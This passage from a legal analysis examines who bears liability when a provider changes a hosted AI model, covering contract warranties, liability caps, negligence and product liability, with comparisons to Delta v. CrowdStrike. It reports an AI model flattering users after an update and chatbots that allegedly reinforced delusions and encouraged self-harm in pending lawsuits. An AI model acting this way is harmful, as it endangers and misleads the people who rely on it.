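Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found much the same in a larger sample. They collected the terms of 86 products between January and May 2025, and 84 excluded or limited warranties. Fifty-eight had an entire-agreement clause, under which the written contract replaces anything the parties said or wrote beforehand. Fifty had both kinds of clause and a third in which users accept the risk of using the product or give up negligence claims.

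These figures show how common the clauses are, not whether courts would enforce them. Newman and Sawicki also left out both enterprise products that rely on private contracts and the cloud services through which many deployers buy models. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) covers contracts closer to a deployer's position. It compares 20 standard contracts from 13 providers, for commercial and consumer use in the UK and Europe, including the providers' duties and their liability for breach.

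Business customers can get warranties that consumers don't, such as OpenAI's warranty that its services will match its documentation in all material respects. An earlier version of the contract, the *Business Terms*, had nearly identical wording.

### If the documentation promises a fixed model

Suppose the provider's documentation states that a dated model name always returns the same model. The agency uses that name, and the provider switches it to a different model without notice. Whether the agency can sue on the documentation depends on several points that no court has yet decided for a hosted model.

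The statement has to cover the change that occurred. Anthropic's promise about pinned names, for example, does not cover safety filters or infrastructure. The agency therefore has a claim if the provider swapped the model (product drift), but probably not if it only changed how it serves the model (version drift).

The statement also has to be part of the bargain. In *Weinstat v. Dentsply* (2010), dentists sued over an ultrasonic cleaning device. The California Court of Appeal held that the device's printed directions could create an express warranty even if the dentists had not relied on them when buying it. Under that approach, the agency would not have to prove that one of its engineers read the documentation before signing up. Courts in some other states require more evidence of reliance. Under the official commentary on the code, an assurance given after the sale can modify the contract.

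The "as is" disclaimer in OpenAI's agreement doesn't cancel the warranty about documentation, because OpenAI made the disclaimer expressly subject to that warranty. Under a contract without such a warranty, the agency could argue that the dated model name describes what it ordered, since it specifies that name in every request. The commentary on the code treats description differently from other warranties, in that a seller cannot use a general disclaimer to escape its duty to deliver what it described.

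An entire-agreement clause is a bigger obstacle. Under section 2-202, if the parties intended a document to be the complete statement of their deal, neither can use earlier statements to add to it. An earlier email from a salesperson promising that pinned models never change would therefore normally have no legal effect. OpenAI has such a clause, but its warranty refers to the documentation and defines it to include whatever the company makes publicly available, so the contract adopts the documentation as a standard.

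Anthropic's position is less clear. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* list documentation among the "Services" they govern, but that definition alone does not promise that the models will match the documentation. Under terms like these, a deployer would have to rely on the model name as a description or show that the written contract was incomplete. Newman and Sawicki cite a 1993 appeals ruling that found a contract incomplete, despite its entire-agreement clause, because it identified no prices, products or services. A deployer whose contract never mentions a model could try the same argument.

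The parties may also dispute which version of the documentation counts. OpenAI's agreement uses dates, such as that of the customer's latest order, to fix which versions of its usage policies apply, but it gives no date for the documentation. OpenAI also agrees to give notice when it changes the agreement or those policies, but doesn't mention changes to the documentation. A provider with this contract could argue that the documentation is whatever its website shows today, so it can edit the page and swap the model on the same day. The agency could reply that a promise the provider can erase at will is worthless, and that a court should prefer a reading that gives the promise some effect. Either way, the agency should save dated copies of the pages it relies on.

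Finally, the mismatch has to be material. The rise in wrong promises is evidence that it was. The provider might say that the new model is better on most tasks and that it never promised accurate answers, but the agency's complaint is that it received a different model from the one it named.

Under the May 2025 wording, the agency would probably have a good claim for breach of warranty if OpenAI swapped a pinned model without changing the documentation. The claim would fail if OpenAI had labeled the model a preview, because the agreement treats preview features as beta services. OpenAI's service terms exclude all warranties for beta services, and those terms prevail over the main agreement in a conflict.

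### Uptime guarantees

Some business customers also get an uptime guarantee, a promise that the service will be available for a stated share of each month, such as 99.9%. Providers usually calculate uptime from the share of requests that fail with a server error. If uptime falls below the promised level, the customer gets a credit against its bill.

In the invented example, the assistant answered all 60,000 conversations, so the service had perfect uptime even though the assistant made 2,400 wrong promises. An uptime guarantee also wouldn't help the health company if a new safety filter made its assistant refuse every question about doses, because a refusal counts as a successful response. Even if a guarantee applied, a 10% credit on a $10,000 monthly bill would be only $1,000.

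### Caps and excluded losses

Providers that give a warranty still limit what they will pay for breaking it. Section 2-719 of the UCC lets sellers set a maximum, called a liability cap, or exclude whole categories of loss. One such category is consequential damages, which are losses that follow from the customer's own circumstances, such as lost profits or money the customer has to pay to others. The table compares the terms of three companies, including Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and lists OpenAI's government contract separately.

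| Agreement | Maximum damages | Main losses excluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Amount the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event | Indirect, incidental and consequential losses, including lost profits |
| OpenAI, US government | The same, but no cap for fraud or for death or injury caused by negligence | The same |
| Anthropic, commercial | Fees paid in the previous twelve months | Indirect, incidental and consequential losses, including lost profits |
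| Cohere | Fees paid or payable in the twelve months before the claim | Indirect, incidental and consequential losses |

The Anthropic and Cohere entries and OpenAI's current terms, dated January 1, 2026, come from ConductAtlas. The government version comes from the agreement OpenAI supplies through the reseller Carahsoft.

Small differences in a liability cap's wording can change how much a deployer can recover. OpenAI's May 2025 cap counts only money already paid, so a deployer that signed up a month before a harmful update could recover at most one month's fees. Cohere's cap also counts fees the customer still owes. OpenAI's cap refers to what the customer paid "to OpenAI", yet the same agreement lets customers pay a reseller. Read literally, it would leave customers who pay a reseller with a cap of zero, though a court would probably look for a reading that avoids this.

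Consumers face lower limits. Newman and Sawicki found caps in 72 of their 86 sets of terms. Twenty-four limited damages to what the user had paid, seven to a fixed sum between $50 and $500, and the other 41 combined the two. Adobe's terms for its Firefly image generator, for example, cap damages at the greater of $100 or three months' payments. An earlier comparison of providers' terms by the law firm Bristows, *The Roadmap episode 29* (January 2025), counted three caps at twelve months' fees and one at €10,000.

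Excluding whole categories of damages can cost a deployer more than the liability cap. If the agency proves a breach of warranty under terms like OpenAI's, its direct loss is the difference in value between the service it paid for and the service it got. Ten days of a $120,000 contract cost about $3,300, so it could claim at most that much as direct loss, even if the model had been worthless throughout. The provider would classify the $630,000 in refunds as consequential damages and most of the $70,000 for investigation as incidental damages, and its terms exclude both. The agency could argue that paying wrongly promised refunds is the direct result of a faulty refund assistant, but the provider sold it a general model, not a refund assistant.

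### When a court may set a limit aside

A limit on remedies can fail if the remedy it leaves is useless. Sellers of equipment often promise only to repair or replace a faulty product. If the seller can't or won't do either, the remedy has "failed of its essential purpose" under section 2-719, and the buyer regains the code's ordinary remedies. Courts disagree about whether the buyer can also recover consequential damages if the contract separately excludes them.

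In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1980), a federal appeals court enforced a contract's exclusion of consequential damages even though the seller never got the computer system to work properly. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, allowed consequential damages because the supplier had failed so completely, never fixing the bugs in its medical laboratory software.

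A deployer that spent months reporting a fault the provider never fixed would resemble the laboratory customer, but the agency would not, because its loss was over in ten days. OpenAI also wrote both of its limits to apply even if a remedy fails of its essential purpose. It is harder to argue that a monetary cap has failed in this way than that a promise to repair has, since the provider can always pay the money.

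Section 2-719 also bars an exclusion of consequential damages that is unconscionable, which roughly means that one side imposed very harsh terms on another that had no real choice. Businesses seldom win with this argument. Newman and Sawicki note that US courts generally enforce such exclusions between companies, but that their effect in online consumer terms remains unsettled.

*Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000) is an unfavorable precedent for deployers. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court nevertheless enforced the license's limits on liability. The agency's loss is similar, although Mortenson's software had the bug when it was installed, whereas the agency's provider introduced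 the problem later.

Deployers can cite *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982) to challenge a provider's warranty disclaimer or limits on damages. A farming company bought tomato-handling equipment that was inadequate for its crop. The California Court of Appeal refused to enforce either the disclaimer or the exclusion of consequential damages, because the farm had had no real chance to negotiate and the seller knew far more about the equipment. A small deployer that clicked through a provider's standard terms could make the same arguments. They are weaker for a company with its own lawyers and a choice of several providers.

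Serious misconduct can remove the limits too. OpenAI's liability cap and its exclusion of certain categories of damages both make an exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct. In California, gross negligence means a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. That would be hard to prove for the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI tested it before release and began withdrawing it within days. It would be easier to prove against a provider that released an update without testing it. Delta Air Lines has alleged gross negligence against the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty software update in 2024.

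A provider that knowingly swaps a pinned model deliberately breaks its promise, but that may not count as willful misconduct. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a dispute over a software contract, New York's highest court held that an exception for "willful acts" covered truly culpable, harmful conduct, but not a supplier's decision to abandon the work out of economic self-interest.

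A California statute bars contracts that excuse a party from liability for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the statute also bars caps on damages for willful injury. Companies can still limit damages for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one, unless the conduct also violates an independent legal duty. A provider that lies to customers about which model they are receiving could violate such a duty, though merely swapping the model might not.

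### Why providers promise so little

Providers have reason to limit their promises because a language model's answers vary and sometimes include invented facts. EM Law (2026), a British law firm, attributes the new disclaimers in AI contracts largely to this unpredictability, and says suppliers use them to make customers responsible for checking the answers. A provider also doesn't know whether a deployer will use its model to write birthday cards or to recommend drug doses.

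A provider that accepted unlimited liability would also have to charge much more, including to customers whose uses carry little risk, because one update can affect many customers at once. If 1,000 deployers like the travel agency each lost $630,000 in the same ten days, the provider would owe $630 million, more than five times the $120 million those deployers pay it in a year.

These reasons justify a cap better than they justify refusing to promise stability. A provider can decline to guarantee that any answer is correct and still promise that a dated model name will keep returning the same model, because it decides when to replace that model. Anthropic already makes that promise in its documentation. A provider could also offer a higher cap at a higher price for deployers with more at stake.

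*Contract and Commercial Law Challenges*, a book chapter on AI contracts, takes a harsher view, describing a situation "ripe for societal harm" in which companies that ought to be responsible can use contracts to limit their liability. But a deployer can share the responsibility. It may have chosen a cheap hosted model knowing that the provider could change it, and the customers it put in front of that model never saw the provider's terms.

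### Reasonableness review in the United Kingdom

British courts can examine disclaimers and caps between businesses more directly. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a contract term cannot exclude or limit liability for death or injury caused by negligence. When a business contracts on its own written standard terms, any limit on its liability for breach of contract must be reasonable. The court judges reasonableness by what the parties knew or should have had in mind when they made the contract, so the seriousness of a later update matters less than whether they could have foreseen one like it.

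When a contract caps liability at a specific sum, the Act directs courts to consider what resources the company has to pay and how far it could have insured itself. Both factors counted against the supplier in *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), which is close to the agency's case. ICL supplied a council with software for administering a local tax. The software overstated the number of people who would pay, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL relied on a £100,000 cap. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance and the council had little bargaining power. The Court of Appeal agreed, although it reduced the damages.

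The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001). Watford claimed £5.5 million over a failed business software system. Its supplier's contract excluded indirect losses and limited liability to the price, about £104,600. The court upheld these terms because both companies were experienced, had negotiated the deal and could judge the risk for themselves. It was reluctant to rewrite such a bargain unless one side had taken unfair advantage of the other.

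The travel agency looks more like the council if it accepted standard terms online. It could add that most competing providers have similar clauses, so it could not have avoided them by shopping around. The provider would point to its low price and the number of customers a single update can harm, and would say that the agency could have tested its assistant every day. The result could depend on how broadly the provider drafted its clause. In *Stewart Gill v. Horatio Myer* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a court must judge a whole term, not just the part the company relies on, so a provider that excludes everything in a single clause risks losing the whole clause.

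A supplier may instead try to prevent the claim from arising by having the customer agree that it did not rely on any statement about accuracy. In English law, this may create a contractual estoppel, which stops the customer from later claiming the opposite. EM Law lists this among the possible effects of AI disclaimers between businesses. In *First Tower Trustees v. CDS* (2018), however, the Court of Appeal applied the reasonableness test to a clause of this kind, which a landlord had invoked to avoid liability for misleading a tenant about asbestos.

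Many British deployers won't be able to rely on the Act. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and applies Irish law to UK customers, so the Act would not normally protect them. Deployers have a better chance of using the Act if they bought the model through a British reseller or software company that contracts under English law.

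## Tort claims against the provider

The disclaimers and caps in a provider's contract bind the deployer that accepted them. The patient who took the wrong dose after an update to the model behind the health company's assistant never agreed to anything with the provider, so those terms don't apply to the patient's claim. If the patient can prove a tort, a cap based on the fees that the health company paid in the previous twelve months does not limit the damages. The travel agency has a weaker claim because it lost only money and accepted the provider's terms.

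Courts worked out most of the rules for both kinds of claim in disputes over cars, drugs and machinery, so applying them to a model update means arguing by analogy.

### What the patient must prove in negligence

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach, a causal link, and harm of a kind the law compensates. The claimant no longer needs a contract with the defendant (privity). In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel although he had bought the car from a dealer. On the same principle, a child injured by a dose that a parent got from a deployer's assistant could sue the provider.

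Providers still dispute the duty. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That suit does not involve a model update. The argument would be weaker against the patient, because the wrong answer would lead to the injury without anyone committing a crime, and any provider knows that people ask language models about medicine.

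To prove a breach, the patient would have to show what a careful provider would have done. It might have tested the new version on medical questions, released it to a small share of traffic first, and kept the old version ready to restore. A claimant would look for evidence like that in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the company released despite some testers' doubts and later withdrew. If the provider quickly restores the old model, the patient may not be able to use that as proof of fault. Federal courts exclude evidence of later repairs offered to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. California's state courts allow it in strict product liability cases.

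A wrong dose that causes lasting injury counts as harm. Claims for emotional injury are harder to win because many states compensate such injury only if the defendant's carelessness also put the claimant in physical danger or caused physical symptoms.

### Whether a hosted model is a product

Strict product liability can spare a claimant from proving fault, but it applies only to products. Law professor Catherine Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts have traditionally asked whether the thing is tangible and whether the seller was really providing a service. Doctors, accountants and travel agents sell services, so their clients have to prove fault. For AI, Sharkey would instead ask whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

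An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), shows why the patient's claim would be difficult. Two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product and held that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A provider would compare its model's answer about a dose to the mushroom book. The patient would respond that the dosing assistant is more like a chart, and that the provider made the model that wrote the answer, while Putnam only published someone else's text.

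*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on an AI chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech.

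The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Judges already disagree about social media apps. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge rejected strict product liability claims over teenagers' use of these apps but let the negligence claims continue. A month later a federal judge in Oakland assessed the same companies' apps feature by feature and allowed product liability claims over some features.

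Under Conway's approach, the patient would do better to complain about the model's design than only that the answer was false. For example, the patient could allege that the update stopped the model from refusing to calculate doses.

### Design defects and missing warnings

US law recognizes three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. A provider's update could introduce one by accident. In August and September 2025, for instance, infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not meant to change the model. Strict liability is strongest for manufacturing defects, because the maker is liable however careful it was.

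A design defect is a fault in a product's plan. According to Sharkey, most courts now ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and some require the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative. After an update, the patient can point to the previous version, which was already in use. If wrong doses rose from 2 to 50 in 200 attempts, the patient can give a jury a simple comparison. The provider would ask the jury to consider the whole model, since the update may have improved thousands of other tasks or closed a security hole. The patient could reply that the provider could have made those improvements while keeping the old behavior for medical questions.

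A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that users would not recognize. The provider doesn't know who the patients are, so it would argue that it warned the health company and relied on that company to pass the warning on. Courts often accept this defense when the buyer understands the risk. But if the provider's only warning was a standing notice that the model makes mistakes, the health company would not learn from it that wrong doses have become 25 times as common since last week.

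### The deployer's part in the product

The provider will argue that it supplied a component and that the health company made the product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective.

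General-purpose suppliers often win under this rule. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), the California Court of Appeal held that GE was not liable to women who blamed their injuries on silicone breast implants, because it had sold silicone in bulk to expert manufacturers and played little part in designing the implants. A provider that offers one model to thousands of deployers is in much the same position as GE, unless its engineers helped build a deployer's product, such as the dosing assistant. Judge Conway let Garcia's claim against Google as a component maker continue because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the Character.AI app.

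Sharkey argues that developers of general models may still be liable for a defective component, and relies partly on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold the US Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts from other companies, and the Supreme Court held that they could have a duty to warn of the asbestos. The decision gives Sharkey's argument only limited support, because it concerned maritime law and equipment that required the dangerous part, and the California Supreme Court largely rejected such claims under state law in 2012.

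The deployer may also have altered the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a molding machine was not liable to a worker hurt through a hole that a plastics company had cut in the machine's safety gate. A provider could raise the same defense, called substantial modification, if the health company had told the model to leave out its usual cautions or had trained it further on its own data.

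An update weakens both defenses because the provider made the last change. The health company chose a component, built its instructions around it and tested the result. The provider then replaced that component in the finished product. If the assistant gave safe answers with the health company's modifications in place until the day of the update, those modifications alone do not explain the injury well, and the provider's change begins to look like the substantial modification.

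### When the sale happens

Under the Restatement, a product is defective only if the defect existed at the time of sale or distribution. The rule makes sense for a machine because the maker can't control what happens to it after it leaves the factory, but that reason doesn't apply to a hosted model, which stays under the provider's control.

Suppose the health company signed up in January, the provider changed the model on June 1, and the patient took the wrong dose on June 5. The date of the sale could be any of the three:

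| If the sale happened | What the court would examine |
|---|---|
| In January, when the deployer signed up | The old model, which was not defective, so the strict liability claim fails and only negligence is left |
| On June 1, when the provider released the update | The new model, and what the provider knew from its tests before release |
| On June 5, when the provider delivered the answer | The new model, and also any complaints the provider received in the first four days |

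The January date would let a provider replace everything it sold without facing strict liability for the replacement. The June 5 date fits how most deployers pay, by the amount of text in each request and answer. The June 1 date has a parallel in a 1994 federal law that ends most suits against the makers of small aircraft after 18 years. If the maker or anyone else installs a new part that later causes an accident, the 18 years start again for that part. Congress wrote that rule only for aircraft, so a court would have to be persuaded to apply the same idea to software.

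The answer matters less in negligence, because a company has to take care whenever it acts, and releasing an update is an act.

### Warnings after an update

Even if an update is not a new sale, the provider may have a duty to warn about dangers it discovers later. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller has this duty if a reasonable person in its position would give the warning. The section directs courts to four points:

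1. The seller has learned, or ought to have learned, of a substantial danger to people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The last three conditions are easier to meet for a hosted model than for a toaster. The provider has an email address for every deployer, can write to all of them within an hour, and knows which ones send requests to the new version. The health company could respond the same day by switching off dosing answers or going back to the old model. The first condition is harder to meet, since the provider may not know that one deployer's assistant has become dangerous until a few health companies report wrong doses.

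Not every state has adopted the duty, and where it exists it covers known risks, not every change. An update that the provider reasonably believes to be harmless would not trigger it. Sharkey compares AI to drugs, whose makers must revise their labels as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a serious hazard, and argues that developers must monitor a model after release as well as test it beforehand. But drug makers answer to a regulator as well as to courts, and US law has no general equivalent for models. European Union law deals more directly with products that change after sale.

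The Restatement generally imposes no duty to recall a product, because finding and retrieving thousands of machines is expensive. That reason is weak when the provider can withdraw an update by redirecting requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day.

### The suits over GPT-4o

Several pending lawsuits blame a model change for an injury, but they concern ChatGPT's own users and people close to them, so no deployer is involved. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one that Zane Shamblin's family filed in Los Angeles in November 2025. The family alleges that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide. The upgrade was the new model's release in May 2024, not the flattering version that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

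The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in April 2025, allege in their amended complaint that in February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules for how its models should handle conversations about suicide, and that his use of ChatGPT then climbed from a few dozen chats a day to about 300. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says he got around its safety measures. A rise in use after a change is some evidence that the change had an effect, though a worsening illness could produce the same pattern.

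In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered twelve suits to proceed together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Shamblin's case is listed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases came from four counties and all arise from GPT-4o.

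The litigation has moved slowly. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Courts have not yet decided whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of these injuries.

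In a suit filed in April 2026, an anonymous woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A ruling that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, even though she was not the user, would help anyone hurt through a deployer's product, because they also have no direct relationship with the provider.

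Any of these plaintiffs who blames the update has to show that the earlier model would have behaved better in the same conversation. They can avoid proving this by blaming the design of GPT-4o as a whole, but then the update is no longer central to their claim.

### A malfunction doctrine for AI models

Much of the patient's difficulty is proving what the provider did wrong, because the provider holds the test results. Product liability law partly addresses this problem. If a nearly new refrigerator catches fire, the owner may not have to identify the faulty part, because refrigerators do not normally catch fire unless they are defective. The owner still has to rule out other likely causes, such as a house fire that started elsewhere.

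In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes bringing this idea into negligence. The claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or if it clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. The claimant would still have to convince the jury, and the provider could still show that it had taken care.

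Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, prefers negligence to product liability as the main basis for claims because negligence does not depend on whether a model is a product. Negligence also covers cases that product liability may miss, such as those involving models that a company uses only internally. Sharkey prefers product liability, partly because it focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct, which is often opaque. The malfunction doctrine would give a negligence claimant some of that advantage.

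A wrong dose from a dosing assistant seems to fit the second situation well. But a provider can reasonably object that language models make mistakes even when their makers are careful. A refrigerator fire suggests a fault because sound refrigerators almost never catch fire. If a carefully built model gives a wrong dose in 1% of attempts, one wrong dose is very weak evidence that the provider was careless. The objection is weaker if an update raised the error rate on the same question from 1% to 25%, because that jump is much harder to reconcile with proper testing. A court could therefore reasonably require evidence of the jump, not just the single error, before sending the case to a jury.

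A provider could also object that it does not control everything that shapes an answer. Like the refrigerator's owner, the patient would have to rule out other causes, such as the health company's instructions or the wording of the question. And it is unclear which expectations are legitimate for a general model that its provider expressly declines to recommend for medical use.

Other scholars, such as Gabriel Weil, would go further than Ramakrishnan. Weil has argued that advanced AI should be subject to punitive damages and to strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence takes better account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. He also concedes that any threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that courts cannot replace regulation before release.

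### The economic loss rule

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That would change the law for deployers, which are now subject to the economic loss rule. Under this rule, a party generally cannot sue in tort for purely financial loss from a failed bargain and must rely on its contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected a tort claim by the companies operating four oil tankers, whose defective turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that commercial parties can bargain over that risk and insure against it.

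The economic loss rule can also bar negligence claims by people who have no contract with the defendant. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they lost when residents moved away. The 2,100 travelers with $300 losses would face a similar argument if they sued the provider in negligence.

The travel agency could try several exceptions:

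- **Injury or damage to other property.** The rule does not apply to these, but the agency suffered neither.
- **Fraud.** A provider that lies about which model it is serving breaks a duty that exists apart from the contract. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the California Supreme Court also allowed some claims for hiding facts while performing a contract. An honest update that turned out badly would not qualify.
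- **A special relationship.** California courts sometimes let a business sue a careless company with which it has no contract, if the work was meant to affect that business in particular. A deployer that buys a model from a reseller might try this against the developer, but it is one customer among thousands.
- **A separate duty in a statute or in the parties' relationship.** Delta Air Lines has relied on this exception against its security supplier.

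Ramakrishnan's proposal would not obviously help the agency either, because misreading a refund policy more often than the previous model did is closer to a clerk's carelessness than to defrauding travelers.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update for its Falcon software, and more than eight million Windows computers crashed. No decided case is closer to a harmful model update. According to Delta Air Lines's complaint (2024), the version of Falcon that Microsoft had certified defined 20 data fields, and the update added a 21st, which made the software read memory it should not have touched. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them one by one.

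Delta alleged that it had not turned on automatic updates and that CrowdStrike sent this one anyway. It also alleged that CrowdStrike released the update to customers all at once with no way to reverse it, and that a test on a single computer would have exposed the fault. In an analysis that Delta quotes, CrowdStrike accepted that it should have released the update in stages. The company has since given customers more control over such updates.

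Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. It puts its loss at $550 million in lost revenue and added costs, less $50 million it saved on fuel, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Delta recovered more slowly than other airlines, which CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame on Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help. A provider would make a similar argument about the travel agency's ten-day delay.

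CrowdStrike's 2022 contract with Delta limits liability and excludes consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to recover "single-digit millions of dollars" at most under these terms, or about 2% of what it claims. On the day Delta sued in Georgia, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to declare that the contract limited its liability and that it had not committed gross negligence or willful misconduct (Ocampo, 2024, *CrowdStrike-Delta lessons for third-party risk management*). Both sides care about gross negligence because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse it.

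In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe decided which of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike could continue. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, so the case will not settle whether an update is a defective product.

The gross negligence claim survived. Ellerbe relied on the allegation about testing a single computer and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Those points explain why the carelessness could count as gross, but not how the claim got past the economic loss rule. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, CrowdStrike attributes this to Delta's allegation of a "confidential relationship" with its supplier, which courts rarely recognize between companies dealing at arm's length.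 Such a relationship could create a duty separate from the contract.

The computer trespass claim survived too. A Georgia statute forbids interfering with someone else's computers without authority, and Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. Ellerbe held that Delta had sufficiently alleged that CrowdStrike knew its access was unauthorized.

CRN reports that Ellerbe dismissed the fraud claim, but a Reuters story carried by KSL says a narrower version continues, over a promise not to put an unauthorized "back door" into Delta's computers. In the passages CRN quotes, Ellerbe rejects the claim only for statements made before the contract took effect in June 2022, which fits a narrowing better than a dismissal.

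Ellerbe rejected Delta's general challenge to the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes the ruling that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have written their contract to avoid the rule. The article's prediction that the cap will apply comes largely from CrowdStrike. Georgia judges dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain that it cannot succeed, so Delta still has to prove what it alleged.

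The case was still in discovery when CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026. The report's legal note, *Commitments and Contingencies*, records about $178 million in expenses from the incident over two financial years, after subtracting expected insurance payments.

A federal judge in Texas dismissed Delta passengers' suit against CrowdStrike in June 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). Their appeal was pending in March 2026. Passengers have been able to pursue Delta itself over refunds, and a judge revived some of their dismissed claims in January 2026, as Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. Airline law would not block claims by most customers harmed by a model update, but the economic loss rule could.

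### How a model update compares

| Point | CrowdStrike's update | An update to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The supplier changed the product for its customers at once | Similar, though some providers release in stages |
| Customer's attempt to refuse | Delta had not turned on automatic updates | A deployer can use a pinned version, but the provider can still change how it serves the model |
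| Where the change happens | On Delta's own computers | On the provider's or reseller's computers |
| What goes wrong | Computers crash within minutes | Answers get worse, perhaps without anyone noticing for days |
| What a test would show | According to Delta, a crash on the first computer | A change in error rates, if the provider tests the deployer's kind of task |
| Contract | Capped damages, in an agreement between two large companies | Capped damages, usually in the provider's standard terms |

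A trespass claim would probably fail, because a provider that alters a model on its own servers has not entered the deployer's computers, even if the deployer asked for a pinned version. Delta's refusal of updates would be a more useful comparison in a contract claim, where the agency could argue that it also refused updates by choosing a dated model name.

Gross negligence would also be harder to prove. Delta can point to a single simple test that CrowdStrike allegedly skipped. A provider may have run thousands of tests, none of them about airline refunds, and failing to foresee one customer's problem is much less serious than a total lack of care. The agency would have a better case if the provider had skipped its normal testing to meet a launch date, or had ignored reports from other deployers while the wrong promises continued.

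Under terms like OpenAI's, the agency may not need a tort claim to benefit from that evidence, because gross negligence lifts the limits on liability. If the agency proves that the provider broke a contractual promise and was grossly negligent, it could seek the whole $700,000 in contract. If the provider broke no promise, the agency would need to show a duty outside the contract, and a click-through account with a model provider is much less likely to count as a "confidential relationship" than the relationship Delta alleges.

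## Updates under European Union product liability and AI law

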